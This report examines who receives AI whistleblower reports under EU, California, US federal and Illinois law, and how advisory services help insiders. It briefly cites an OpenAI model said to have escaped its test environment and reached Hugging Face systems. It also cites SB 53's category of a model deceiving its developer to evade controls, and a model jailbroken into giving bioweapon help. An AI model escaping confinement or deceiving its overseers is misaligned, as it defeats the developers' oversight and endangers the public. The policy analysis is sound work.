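# Technical expertise for AI whistleblower reports: regulators' staff, outside experts and independent advice

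## Who receives AI safety reports and what they must be able to judge

A whistleblower reports wrongdoing or danger they learned of through work, as an employee, contractor or outside evaluator. At a company that develops artificial intelligence (AI), the report may concern a model that gives real help with building a weapon, or a test result that the company has misdescribed to the public. The whistleblower may take it to a receiving authority, which is a public body that accepts these reports, such as the European Union's AI Office or California's Attorney General. An advisory service works on the whistleblower's side. It helps them assess the concern and their options before reporting, but does not investigate. The AI Whistleblower Initiative (AIWI), a nonprofit, does some of this work by connecting insiders with pro bono lawyers and AI experts.

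The subject drew wide attention in June 2024, when 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind signed an open letter claiming a "right to warn" about advanced AI. One of them, Daniel Kokotajlo, had risked nearly $2 million of vested equity by refusing to sign a lifelong non-disparagement agreement with OpenAI. The signatories complained that ordinary whistleblower law did not help them, because the risks they feared were not yet illegal (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026, *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try*). AIWI's *AI Companies* quotes a demand from AI insiders that companies provide an anonymous way to reach the board, regulators and an independent organization "with relevant expertise".

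### From a doubt to an assessed report

The Institute for Law & AI's *How to design AI whistleblower legislation* describes a hypothetical case. A company's internal safety tests show that its model, after a little jailbreaking (prompting that gets round its safeguards), gives very effective help to someone trying to make a biological weapon. The company decides to release the model anyway, and an employee who worked on the tests wants the government to know.

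The employee is unsure at first. The test may have been faulty, the model's answers may go no further than a textbook, or another team may have already fixed the problem. A lawyer can explain which law might cover the concern, and a specialist can explain how much the test result supports. Many people also raise the matter inside the company first. Three quarters of those who received whistleblower awards from the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) had done so, according to figures from 2021 that AIWI cites. Transformer's *Can AI embrace whistleblowing?* reports that nearly all of the journalist's sources had tried an official channel before they approached the media.

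If the employee does report to an authority, the next stage is triage, in which staff sort reports by jurisdiction, urgency and the expertise they need. A mistake here is hard to correct later, because an official who does not recognise a serious result has no reason to pass it to someone who would. The weapons report probably needs two kinds of specialist, one who understands how to test a model and one who understands the biology. They assess whether the reported facts are plausible, what they imply and what evidence would confirm or refute them. Their assessment is not yet a finding against the company. If the authority has the power and sees reason to, it then opens an investigation, in which it can ask the company for test records and question its staff. It also gives feedback to the whistleblower, who may be the only person able to supply a missing detail.

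### Retaliation complaints and reports of danger

If the company then dismisses the employee, the employee can file a retaliation complaint, a claim that an employer punished someone for reporting. This complaint usually goes to a different body from the one that received the report. According to the Institute for Law & AI, most of the industry-specific federal statutes in the United States let the employee either complain to the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA), the workplace safety agency, or sue in federal court. The remedy is often money or getting the job back. In California, the Labor Commissioner can fine an employer up to $10,000 per violation, and the employee can sue for damages.

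Whoever handles a retaliation complaint has to establish whether the person made a protected report, whether the employer acted against that person, and whether the report was the reason. These are familiar questions of employment law. According to Sayidali and colleagues, OpenAI dismissed a senior safety executive in January 2026, within weeks of her objecting to a product launch. The company said the dismissal was unrelated to her objections and gave another reason, which she denies. A tribunal could examine that dispute through dates, messages and the treatment of other staff without deciding whether the product was safe.

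The two roles overlap somewhat. Many whistleblower laws protect a person who reasonably believed there was a danger, even if they were mistaken, so a labour agency may have to decide whether a competent tester could have read the results as showing one. An expert witness can help with this. The authority that receives the report has a much harder task, because it must judge whether the danger is real and decide what to do about it, possibly before the company releases the model. This is the body that needs lasting access to AI expertise.

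Much of the legislative effort in the United States has focused on preventing retaliation. The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would create employment protections for people who disclose AI dangers. Such a law would make reporting safer, but it would not by itself give the recipient of a report anyone who can understand it.

### Where a report can go as of December 2026

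**European Union.** The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the AI Act's rules on general-purpose models. It opened a whistleblower channel on 24 November 2025, which AIWI's *EU AI Office Whistleblowing Channel Announced* (2025) calls the first AI-specialised channel in the world. According to the Commission, people with a professional connection to providers of general-purpose models, or of other AI systems within the Office's enforcement powers, can use the channel to report harmful practices or violations of the Act anonymously. A separate tool takes complaints about alleged infringements by providers within the Office's powers.

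People outside the EU can also use the whistleblower channel. An employee in California would get the Office's confidentiality commitments but no European protection against retaliation. That protection depends on the law that governs the person's employment and, for reports under the AI Act, was due to begin in August 2026.

Blueprint for Free Speech's *EU launches world's first whistleblower mailbox for AI* notes that the AI Office will advise people when a report about a less powerful system is better sent to an agency in a member state. The national authorities, which may differ from country to country, therefore also need expertise, because they cannot count on the AI Office to assess every difficult case for them.

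**California.** Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, the state's law on frontier developers (companies that train the most capable general-purpose models), in September 2025. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* explains who is protected. Any employee is protected when reporting a violation of the law to the government. Only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents are protected when reporting a catastrophic risk that involves no violation of the law. They may report it to the Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. Contractors and outside evaluation firms are not protected, although they often do the testing.

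The Attorney General enforces the act's civil penalties, and employees' reports are exempt from the state's public records law, according to the bill text published by the law firm Sidley. But the Institute for Law & AI finds no clear mandate for the Attorney General to intervene when a danger involves no violation.

Companies must send their own reports of critical safety incidents to the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which lacks clear powers to make a company change its behaviour. The same event could therefore be reported to that office by the company and to the Attorney General by an employee. The Institute wants both bodies to obtain specialised expertise and work closely together. Little public evidence exists so far on how the Attorney General handles employees' reports, because the duty to publish yearly summaries of them does not take effect until 1 January 2027, according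 to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*.

**US federal government.** SB 53 protects reports to "a federal authority", but the Institute for Law & AI found in early 2026 that no federal authority had established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) reports that the AI Whistleblower Protection Act was still pending in November 2026, after Grassley had tried in late September to pass it by unanimous consent. Smulison's *The Future of AI Regulation*, written for the National Whistleblower Center, which supports the bill, says it would protect disclosures to federal regulators, the Attorney General, law enforcement agencies and Congress. This list leaves open which recipients would have the staff to assess a report about a model.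 The Institute for Law & AI has argued that any federal law should include a formal reporting process, such as a hotline or a designated office.

Other federal proposals could again change who receives reports. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act, a House bill of July 2026, would bring the frontier safety laws of California, New York and Illinois under federal rules. It cites the office of a co-author of the draft on which the bill is based. After the midterm elections, *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) still found it unclear what form Congress's work on AI would take.

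In the meantime, some insiders can frame their concern as one that an existing regulator handles. The SEC is a possible recipient if a company has materially misled its shareholders about safety. In 2024, OpenAI employees had their lawyers write to the SEC about the company's nondisclosure agreements, which arguably breached securities rules. The SEC knows how to assess such agreements, but it would have needed quite different expertise to judge a report about what a model can do.

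General whistleblower statutes in New York and Illinois can protect an employee who reports a public danger even if the employer has broken no law. These statutes deal with retaliation, not with which body should judge an AI danger, so an employee there should check whether the state's frontier law names a recipient. In the United Kingdom, much depends on the official list of "prescribed persons", the outside bodies to which a worker can make a protected disclosure, each for its own subjects.

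### Why AI reports are hard to judge

Inspectors in older fields can often compare a reported fact with an accepted limit, but AI has few such limits. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), which Governor Newsom requested, describes the scientific foundations of modern AI as immature and notes the lack of a rigorous science of AI evaluation. A model evaluation tests what a model can do or tends to do. Its result depends on choices such as how the testers word the prompts, which tools they give the model and how many attempts they allow, so two competent teams may get different results on the same model without either hiding anything.

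Under SB 53, one kind of critical safety incident is a model deceiving its developer to get round the developer's controls. It counts only if the behaviour occurred outside a test designed to provoke it and shows a materially increased catastrophic risk. An official therefore has to examine a record of the model's behaviour and decide whether it shows deception or an ordinary malfunction, whether a test was designed to provoke it, and whether the risk has materially increased. The act defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk of death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or of more than $1 billion in damage (reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California § 1107*, 2025). An official cannot tell from a log file alone whether a risk meets this threshold, which the Institute for Law & AI considers difficult to calculate because the risks are novel and probabilistic.

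The company also holds most of the evidence. Bommasani and colleagues find "systemic opacity in key areas" of the industry, and a whistleblower may have seen only part of the relevant material, perhaps a chart in a meeting or one team's results. US federal law gives immunity to a person who discloses a trade secret in confidence to the government or to an attorney, but only if the purpose is to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. If the danger breaks no law, a cautious employee has good reason to leave the documents behind and describe them from memory. The authority then needs somebody who can judge whether the description is consistent and who knows to ask the company for the model version, the prompts, the number of attempts and the safeguards that were switched on.

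Officials may also receive a warning when there is no law to apply. Sayidali and colleagues discuss an OpenAI model that, during a cybersecurity evaluation in 2026, broke out of its test environment through a previously unknown vulnerability and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. If an employee had foreseen this and warned a government body, it is unclear whether current law would have protected that person. The official receiving the warning would have had no offence to look for, so its seriousness would have depended almost entirely on a technical judgement about what the model could do and how well the test environment would hold. Expertise would have helped the official make that judgement but would not have given them the power to act on it.

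### What insiders told AIWI

AIWI surveyed insiders at frontier AI companies in 2025 and concluded that they urgently need a specialised channel. One anonymous respondent wanted a channel where "sharing information through it is both authorized and appropriate". Another thought a dedicated channel would "help normalize and institutionalize whistleblowing". AIWI's campaign page quotes one respondent who felt poorly informed about their company's procedures and uncomfortable asking about them, and another who expected "subtle, indirect consequences" for using official channels. In separate interviews with current and former insiders, AIWI found that a large share did not know or understand their company's internal system.

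These remarks are plausible, but they are weak evidence. AIWI gives no sample size, response rate or method alongside the quotations, so they show that some insiders hold these views, but not how many do. AIWI also campaigns for better channels and has disclosed that it gave limited input on the policies of the AI Office's channel. A later survey, which AIWI developed with Coventry University, has a fuller account of its method, including checks that respondents work at AI companies. The survey covers how concerns are evaluated and what keeps people from speaking up, but AIWI has not yet released results.

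Insiders' behavior partly supports this. AIWI's *Anonymous Sources* covers 30 selected cases of anonymous disclosure between March 2025 and February 2026. In the 16 cases that concerned AI safety, the insiders went through journalists. Because the cases were selected, they can't be used to estimate how common this is, and some of these insiders may have preferred a journalist to even a good official channel.

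The authority needs people who can judge a technical report, either on its own staff or outside it. The person with the concern needs independent advice before reporting because, in AIWI's words, understanding whether one should be concerned "is not trivial in frontier AI". AIWI hopes the AI Office's channel can also partly meet this second need by evaluating concerns that people submit anonymously. That may work for someone who has already decided to approach a regulator, but an employee who is still unsure may not want to ask a body that can open an investigation in response.

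## Testing whether a concern falls within a law or policy

An employee with an unresolved concern can work out much of their legal position before they contact anyone who has the power to investigate. Whether a law protects their report depends on five questions:

1. Does the law cover this person? This is a legal question about their job or contract.
2. Does it cover the company? This is also legal, but some laws draw the line by the amount of computing used in training, which only technical records can show.
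3. Does it cover the subject? The law defines the danger or breach, and a specialist often has to judge whether the facts amount to one.
4. Does the person's belief meet the standard? The standard is legal, but applying it means asking what a competent person could conclude from the evidence.
5. Is this the right recipient? This is mostly legal.

A lawyer or an advisory service can help determine whether a law or policy covers a concern. If one law does not apply, another may still cover the same facts.

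An invented case illustrates the questions. A company in California tests whether version 1 of its model helps people make biological weapons, finds that it helps little more than textbooks do, and releases it. Three months later, the company releases version 2, which has had further training. In the report published with version 2, the company writes that "the model" went through a biological-weapons evaluation and gives the reassuring result. An employee on the safety team sees in the test records that the evaluation used version 1. She looks for a test of version 2 and finds none.

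### Four laws compared

The European Union's Whistleblower Directive, *Directive (EU) 2019/1937* (2019), protects people who report breaches of EU law in certain fields. Article 87 of the AI Act, reproduced in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 87*, extends the Directive to infringements of the Act. In a guide on the Future of Life Institute's AI Act website, Koivula and Koch write that this protection applies from 2 August 2026, and warn that some member states may be slow to implement it.

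California's rules are in *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), but some commentary describes an earlier draft. The Institute for Law & AI's guide to designing whistleblower laws, for example, discusses a version that covered contractors and set a threshold of more than 100 people killed or seriously injured. The enacted threshold is more than 50 people, and a California Legislature analysis lists the removal of contractors among the amendments.

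The third text, the U.S. Congress' *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (2025), is still a bill, which the Senate referred to a committee in May 2025. Nobody can rely on it unless it becomes law. The fourth is Illinois's general whistleblower law. The Institute for Law & AI treats its broad wording as a model for AI legislation.

| | AI Act with the EU Directive | SB 53 | Proposed federal act | Illinois law |
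|---|---|---|---|---|
| Person | Anyone who learned of the breach through work, including contractors, volunteers, job applicants and former staff | Employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents | Current and former employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Company | Companies with duties under the AI Act | Developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations | Any employer engaged in commerce | Employers in any industry |
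| Subject | Infringements of the AI Act, including conduct that defeats its purpose | A specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or a violation of SB 53's transparency rules | A violation of federal law, a failure to respond properly to a substantial and specific danger, or a security lapse that could allow theft of advanced AI | An activity that poses a substantial and specific danger to employees, public health or safety |
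| Belief | Reasonable grounds | Reasonable cause | Reasonable belief | Good faith |
| Recipient | The company, a national authority or an EU body; the public in limited cases | The Attorney General, a federal authority or certain people in the company | Regulators, law enforcement, the Attorney General, Congress or certain people in the company | A fairly wide range of recipients |

### The person and the company

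The employee in the invented case assesses biological risk for a living, so she almost certainly meets SB 53's definition of a covered employee, which depends on a person's responsibilities rather than job title. A colleague in communications who drafted the report probably falls outside it. He could still tell the government about a misleading statement, because California's general whistleblower law protects any employee who reports a violation and SB 53 leaves that right intact. He would have much weaker protection if he reported only a danger and not a violation.

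If an outside contractor had found the mismatch, SB 53 would not protect them. The Directive would, if EU law governs the working relationship. Koivula and Koch explain that citizenship is irrelevant and that a person outside the EU can qualify through an EU employment contract. The federal bill would also cover independent contractors, but it defines an employer as someone who pays for the work, which seems to leave out unpaid testers, whereas the Directive expressly includes volunteers.

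Safety staff face a further difficulty because finding problems is their job. Ganz and Koch (2026) warn in *AI Whistleblowing Law* that an employer may argue that a tester who raised a concern was only doing her ordinary work and so made no protected disclosure. They want legislation to rule this argument out. Both advocate stronger protection, and Koch founded AIWI, but this employee does face the problem they describe. She would naturally mention the version mismatch in a routine message to her manager, and might later have to show that the message was a report.

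A tester may find it hard to tell whether SB 53 covers a company, because they may not know how much computing was used to train its models. The law applies to a developer that has trained, or begun to train, a model using more than 10^26 computing operations, counting the original training and any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning. If a company used 9 × 10^25 operations to train version 1 and another 2 × 10^25 to turn it into version 2, version 1 is below the threshold, but the total for version 2, 1.1 × 10^26, is above it.

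Only "large" frontier developers must publish a safety framework, follow it and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk when they release a model. A developer is large if it and its affiliates together had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. The California Legislature has told the state's Department of Technology to review the definitions of frontier models and developers every year, starting by 1 January 2027. The department must consider whether outsiders can verify that a company meets the definitions, and being able to verify this would also help employees.

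### A danger or a violation

Under SB 53 the employee could describe her concern as a danger or as a violation, and the evidence she needs is quite different.

To report a danger, she needs reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. Besides the thresholds of 50 people or $1 billion, the harm must arise from a single incident in which the model does one of three things:

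- It gives expert-level help with creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carries out a cyberattack, or conduct that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It evades the control of its developer or user.

The first item fits her subject, but she has little evidence. Without the test, nobody knows how much help version 2 gives, and she would need some reason to think the help is dangerous. A colleague's informal trial might supply one, for example if version 2 corrected a mistake in a laboratory procedure that version 1 had missed. A biologist would then have to judge whether this was expert-level help and whether it could contribute to a mass-casualty attack. SB 53 also excludes information that anyone can find in a substantially similar form from a source other than a foundation model,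 so the biologist would have to compare the answer with textbooks and published papers. The company could not invoke this exclusion by showing that a rival's model gives the same answer.

The violation is easier to support because the employee does not need to show that version 2 is dangerous. SB 53 forbids frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models. She has the published report and the test records, which appear to conflict. The rule does not apply to statements made in good faith that were reasonable under the circumstances, so the company might reply that its testers had sound reasons to expect the same result from both versions.

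Two more rules may apply if the company is a large developer. It must summarise its risk assessments when it releases a new model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It must also comply with its own published framework. If the company promises in its framework to run a biological evaluation on every version before release, the employee needs little technical knowledge to spot a breach by comparing that promise with the test dates. The Attorney General can seek up to $1 million per violation from a large developer. A smaller frontier developer can also break the rule on misleading statements, but SB 53's civil penalty does not apply to it.

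The other laws apply differently to these facts. In the EU, the employee would have to connect the missing test to a duty in the AI Act, most likely the Article 55 duty to evaluate general-purpose models with systemic risk. Even if the company answered that it had carried out an evaluation, the concern might still fall within the Directive, which also covers attempts to conceal a breach and acts that are formally lawful but defeat the purpose of a rule. National law could still leave her unprotected. According to an assessment published by EU Monitor, several member states omitted key elements such as "reasonable suspicions", likely future breaches or attempts at concealment when they wrote the Directive into their own law.

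The answer could also change if the company kept version 2 for internal use. Koivula and Koch consider it unclear whether EU protection would cover risks that arise only from internal deployment. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk covers risks from developing, storing or using a model, so a danger inside the company can qualify under that law.

Under the federal bill, a misleading report would qualify if it broke a federal law. Otherwise the employee would have to reasonably believe that there was a substantial and specific danger and that the company had failed to respond to it appropriately. Both points would require technical judgement, whereas the Illinois test requires it only for the danger. The Illinois test doesn't set a casualty figure or list the ways the harm must happen, but the danger must be specific. A worrying result from version 2 would be a much stronger basis than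 a general belief that companies should not release untested models, which would probably fall short.

### How much the versions differ

Whether the company's statement was materially misleading depends largely on what changed between the two versions. If the further training only improved the layout of the model's answers, readers can probably still learn most of what they need from the result for version 1. The company described its test carelessly, but few readers would have judged the risk differently had they known the test was on version 1. If the company instead trained version 2 intensively on scientific problem-solving, or gave it tools for searching the literature and designing experiments, the old result is a poor guide to the new model.

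A specialist couldn't settle this from the version number or the amount of extra computing alone. In the example above, the additional training used less than a quarter of the original computing, but a small amount of training on the relevant skill can matter more than a large amount on something else. The specialist would want to know what data and methods the company used, which tools it added, and whether it changed the safeguards. They could also compare the two versions' results on ordinary biology tests the company had already run.

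The best evidence would come from repeating the biological-weapons evaluation on version 2 with the same prompts, tools and number of attempts. Suppose version 1 solved 20 of 100 tasks. If version 2 solves 22, chance could easily explain the difference, and the published result was close to the truth. If version 2 solves 45, chance is a very unlikely explanation, and the company gave readers a seriously wrong impression. A score of 45 could therefore be strong evidence of a violation, but it would not prove a catastrophic risk, because the tasks may be much easier than making a weapon.

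The law gives a large developer some control over when a changed model requires new disclosures. The developer must explain in its framework how it decides that a model has changed enough. It could choose a measurable trigger, such as a certain rise in test scores, or leave the decision to its managers' judgement. The less precise the criterion, the more an employee needs a specialist to say whether the company applied it sensibly.

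The employee probably cannot repeat the evaluation without permission, and doing so secretly might cause further problems. She only needs to know enough to reasonably believe that the difference matters. An authority can later ask the company for the remaining information.

### How reasonable belief protects a mistaken reporter

Suppose another team did test version 2 and kept the results in a system the employee could not see. In that case, the published report was accurate and her concern was mistaken. She would still have a good claim to protection, because she had seen the records for version 1, looked for a later test and found none.

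The European Union explains this principle in the Directive's recitals, the introductory paragraphs that set out its reasoning. To be protected, a person must have reasonable grounds to believe, given the information available at the time, that the report is true. An honest mistake does not remove the protection, and the person's motives are irrelevant. People may report reasonable suspicions without proof. Unsubstantiated rumours do not qualify, so the employee would be in a weaker position if she had only heard over lunch that nobody tested the new version. The Directive also does not protect knowingly false reports. If a colleague had sent her the results for version 2 and she reported that no test existed, she could face a penalty.

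Ganz and Koch define a reasonable belief as one that a reasonable person with similar expertise would hold in equivalent circumstances. This definition helps non-specialists. The colleague in communications might reasonably think that any change of version makes an old test useless. A professional tester should know that some changes hardly affect the result, so a court could expect her to have looked at what changed. An expert's belief may therefore be held to a stricter standard, although she is better able to meet it. Where competent testers disagree about how far an old result applies to a new version, it would be harsh to call either view unreasonable.

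Good faith is a different standard that depends on whether the person honestly holds the belief. Under SB 53, a large developer's anonymous internal channel must accept a concern that a covered employee holds in good faith, but the ban on retaliation applies only if the employee has reasonable cause to believe it. An employee with an honest hunch can therefore be entitled to use the channel without being clearly protected if the company identifies her and retaliates.

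In SB 53, the belief standard applies to what the information shows. An employee who wrongly thinks that her job makes her a covered employee, or that her company passed the computing threshold, cannot count on it in the same way. The Directive's protection is broader, because it also covers a person who had reasonable grounds to believe that the information fell within its scope. Before a report in California, it therefore makes sense to confirm as firmly as possible that the law covers the person, the company and the recipient, and to accept more uncertainty about the danger itself.

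Even if the employee is protected for making her report, the Attorney General would still have to show that the company's statement was materially false or misleading, and the company could defend it as honest and reasonable. A court could find that both the employee and the company had good grounds for what they said.

### Choosing the recipient and the documents

Inside the company, SB 53 protects a report to a person with authority over the employee or to another covered employee who can investigate or correct the problem. Outside the company, the Attorney General is a better choice than the Governor's Office of Emergency Services, which SB 53 does not list as a recipient of protected reports. Members of the public can report critical safety incidents to that office, but her case does not look like such an incident, since no harm has occurred and the model has not deceived its developer.

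Koivula and Koch, writing before the AI Office opened its own channel, expected people reporting under the AI Act to be best protected if they went to national authorities, which could refer cases to the EU. The Directive protects people who report to EU bodies on the same conditions as those who report to national authorities, so going directly to the AI Office now seems reasonable for a concern about a general-purpose model. The Office aims to tell a whistleblower within fourteen working days whether it is competent to handle the report, according to eucrim's *Commission Launches AI Act Whistleblower Tool*.

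How the employee describes her concern also affects what she can safely hand over. Federal immunity for disclosing trade secrets requires a suspected violation of law, so she has a firmer basis for giving test records to the Attorney General if she reports the misleading statement than if she reports only a danger. In the EU, a person who meets the Directive's conditions may disclose trade secrets if they have reasonable grounds to believe that this is necessary to reveal the breach. Here, the test dates and version identifiers would probably be necessary, but the model's weights (the numerical parameters that largely determine what it can do) seem unlikely to be.

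### Scope under a company's own policy

Many people raise a concern internally first, and the company's policy determines which concerns its internal channel accepts. The law sets a minimum, which differs between California and the EU, but a company may accept more, such as reports of breaches of its internal rules.

California's SB 53 requires large frontier developers to let covered employees report anonymously if they believe in good faith that the company's activities present a catastrophic danger or violate the law's transparency rules. The company must update the employee every month and share the reports every quarter with its officers and directors, except any the employee accuses. A policy could meet these requirements and still exclude contractors, staff in other departments and dangers below the catastrophic threshold.

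The EU Directive requires every company with 50 or more workers to have a reporting channel. The channel must be open to all workers and cover breaches of law in the fields the Directive lists, and the company may open it to contractors and others. An impartial person or department must follow up on each report and give feedback within three months of acknowledging it. The EU minimum therefore covers more people than California's, but California's includes some dangers that break no law.

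In both places the company makes the first decision about scope. In the invented case, a compliance officer might classify the version mismatch as a documentation error and send it back to the team that wrote the report. That decision would rest on the technical assumption that the two versions are much the same, even though it would look administrative. Ganz and Koch recommend that the board govern the channel, independently of executives and the legal team. This would reduce the conflict of interest, but the board would still need someone who could compare the versions.

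The company's decision does not bind a regulator or a court. Under the Directive, a person can report to an authority without first using the internal channel, and no company policy can waive that person's protection. SB 53 also forbids a frontier developer from adopting a policy or contract that prevents a protected disclosure.

SB 53 requires a large developer to comply with its published safety framework, so the same conduct can break the law at one company but not at another. For example, one company might promise to repeat its biological evaluation before every release, and another only after a substantial gain in capability. If both release a second version without repeating the evaluation, an employee at the first company can point to a plain breach, while an employee at the second has to show that the gain was substantial. Companies can revise their frameworks if they publish any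 material change and a justification within 30 days, so the employee should check the text that applied on the release date.

### Broad or narrow scope

The Institute for Law & AI gives an example of what a narrow law can miss. A company's tests show that its model gives extremely effective guidance on building conventional explosives and using them in terrorist attacks. The company conceals the results and makes false statements about them. The Institute concluded that the draft of SB 53 would probably not protect an employee who reported this, because its list of dangers did not include conventional explosives. The enacted list doesn't include them either. An employee might find another violation to report, such as a false statement about compliance with the company's framework, but would have to look for one because the law doesn't cover the obvious danger.

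Ganz and Koch would prefer a law that covers dangers to public health, public safety or national security however they arise. As a fallback, they would keep a threshold like SB 53's but drop the list of pathways. Their argument is persuasive because a law's drafters cannot foresee everything a new model will be able to do. The federal law that protects government employees already uses the phrase "substantial and specific danger", so courts and lawyers would not have to interpret it from scratch.

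One argument for limiting a law to a list of subjects is that employees and companies know in advance what it covers. Another is that broader protection could expose sensitive information. The Institute for Law & AI warns that a law protecting every disclosure about frontier models would let a company obtain a competitor's secrets by hiring its staff. Public disclosure of a dangerous capability could also help other people reproduce it.

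A narrow law such as SB 53 gives employees only partial certainty, mainly about what it excludes. An employee can tell from SB 53's list of covered risks that conventional explosives are excluded. For a biological concern, they still have to estimate whether the model's help is expert-level, whether it would contribute materially to the harm, and whether more than 50 people could die or be seriously injured.

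The worry about secrets is more serious, but it is more about who receives the information than which dangers qualify. The Institute suggests that legislators could protect reports of any substantial and specific danger and, if companies fear for their trade secrets, limit the protection to reports made to a designated government office that can handle them securely. This seems the better compromise, because it would protect an employee who finds an unforeseen danger without giving her a general right to publish her employer's research. It would also give that office more work, since it would need specialists to judge which of the concerns that fit no list were serious.

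## Giving people independent advice before they report

The tester in the invented case, who cannot find a biological-weapons evaluation of version 2, could take her concern straight to California's Attorney General. Or she could first talk to someone who has no power over her employer and no duty to act on what she tells them. That person could help her work out whether the missing test is worrying, whether a law covers it, who should hear about it and what she risks by speaking up.

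She may need more than one adviser. AIWI recommends that insiders see an independent whistleblower lawyer before they escalate a serious concern. A lawyer can say which protections apply, whether internal reporting is safe and how to document the problem lawfully. The company's lawyers cannot take this role, because they must act in the company's interest. But few lawyers will know whether further training has made an old test result worthless. She needs someone who evaluates models, and possibly a biologist, to judge that.

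### What advice can settle

Lawyers can answer some legal questions with near certainty. For example, a lawyer can read SB 53 and tell an outside contractor that the act does not protect them. Advice about where to report can be just as definite, and people often lack it. *Impact Report 2025* (2026), from the British whistleblowing charity Protect, quotes a caller who had not thought that going to the Care Quality Commission, England's health and social care regulator, was an option. They later took their case there.

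Technical answers are usually conditional. A specialist who has not seen the company's records can say which kinds of further training call for a new biological evaluation, but the employee has to say what the company changed.

Advice about risk is less exact. In 2025, 71% of the whistleblowers who contacted Protect said that their employer had victimised, suspended or dismissed them or forced them to resign. People who are already in trouble have more reason to call, so this figure doesn't measure the tester's own risk. An adviser can say more about her position by asking, for example, how many colleagues have opened the same test records, since that affects how easily the company could guess who reported.

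An adviser cannot make the company reveal whether another team tested version 2, but an authority may be able to. The authority decides for itself whether to take the case. If the company dismisses the tester, a court or labour agency decides whether her belief was reasonable and whether the law protected her.

No advisory service is known to give opinions on scope that bind a regulator. AIWI's *Third Opinion*, which puts insiders' questions to outside specialists, does not guarantee that the specialists' answers are correct. The closest equivalent in EU law is a certificate that a person qualifies for protection, which member states may offer under the Whistleblower Directive. The certificate does not oblige a regulator to take up the report, and the Directive's recitals leave the final decision about protection to the courts.

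An opinion may still be useful as evidence. If a competent specialist told the tester that version 2 needed a new evaluation, she can show a court that her belief was more than a hunch. If the specialist told her that the old result was still valid and she reported anyway, the opinion could help the company.

### The duty in Article 20

Article 20 of the Directive requires member states to give whistleblowers access to comprehensive and independent information and advice, free of charge. The advice must cover the available procedures and remedies, protection against retaliation, and the rights of anyone accused in the report. Member states must also provide legal aid in certain proceedings, and they may add financial and psychological support. They can give these tasks to an information centre or to a single independent authority.

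Article 20 requires advice only on legal or procedural subjects, so a member state could comply without employing anyone who can say whether a test result is alarming. The duty falls on the member states, not the EU AI Office, so an engineer in California who is thinking of writing to the Office has no clear claim to this advice.

### Four ways to organise advice

A government could set up a statutory adviser, as the Netherlands did with its House for Whistleblowers (Huis voor Klokkenluiders). It could also rely on a charity such as Protect or a specialist service such as Third Opinion, or let the authority that receives reports advise people itself.

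| | House for Whistleblowers | Protect | Third Opinion | Receiving authority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Independence | Public body that also investigates | Charity that also sells services to employers | Nonprofit that does not investigate | May later investigate the same concern |
| Expertise | Whistleblower law and procedure | Whistleblower law, with help from volunteer lawyers | Specialists recruited for each question | Its own remit; technical skill depends on its staff |
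| Confidentiality | Separate department for advice | Confidential legal advice | Anonymous, but probably not legally privileged | Depends on its rules on records and its duties to act |
| Funding | Dutch state | Work for employers, public contracts and donations | Free to users | The authority's budget |
| Reach | 697 new advice requests in 2025 | 3,589 new cases in 2025 | No published figures | Varies |

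The House for Whistleblowers (Huis voor Klokkenluiders) helps people raise a concern with their employer or guides them to an authority that can investigate. That authority may be the House itself or a specialist body such as the data protection authority or the health inspectorate. Its annual report, *Jaarverslag 2025* (2026), records 697 requests in 2025, about 50% more than in 2024. *Jaarverslag 2023* (2024) records 369 in 2023, so demand nearly doubled in two years.

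In 2025 the House classified 41 new requests as suspected wrongdoing under Dutch whistleblower law, little changed from 37 in 2023. It also had 49 cases left over from earlier years, so it worked on 90 in total. The House attributes the small number of new cases to the help it gives at first contact. A new advice service for AI whistleblowers should probably expect a similar mix of many short conversations and a few cases that take months.

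In one of the House's examples, a school employee reported that the school was ignoring fire-safety rules in its chemistry classroom. The school did nothing until the House contacted it, and then followed the rules. This solved the problem efficiently, but contacting an AI company in the same way could expose the employee, because perhaps five people there know that a test is missing. An adviser on AI concerns should contact nobody without the explicit consent of the person being advised, which is also Third Opinion's policy.

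Early advice can also prevent the common mistake of raising a possible wrongdoing with a manager without calling it a report. The Huis voor Klokkenluiders finds that the manager sometimes does nothing in these cases, and that some of the employees have already suffered retaliation by the time they contact the Huis. The tester runs the same risk. An adviser would tell her to write that she is reporting a concern, address the report to the right person and note the date.

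The House depends on the government for money. In March 2025 the Huis voor Klokkenluiders (2025) told the interior ministry that it lacked the means to carry out its public task. In August 2026 the minister wrote to parliament that whistleblowers must be able to count on suitable free support (Ministerie van BZK, *Brief van de minister van Binnenlandse Zaken en Koninkrijksrelaties*, 2026). In 2025 the House referred 38 people for legal aid or mediation and 14 for psychosocial support. An earlier letter from the Ministerie van BZK places the money for such support in the ministry's own budget, although a parliamentary motion had asked for a plan to make the whistleblower fund independent. This arrangement is most awkward for a civil servant who wants to report the ministry itself. It could also trouble an employee of an AI company that is a major government supplier.

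**Protect** gives workers free, confidential legal advice by phone and online. A qualified solicitor supervises the advice line, which handled 3,336 cases in 2024, according to the New Law Journal (2025). Volunteer solicitors and barristers sometimes help with drafting, complex points of law or assessing whether a claim is likely to succeed.

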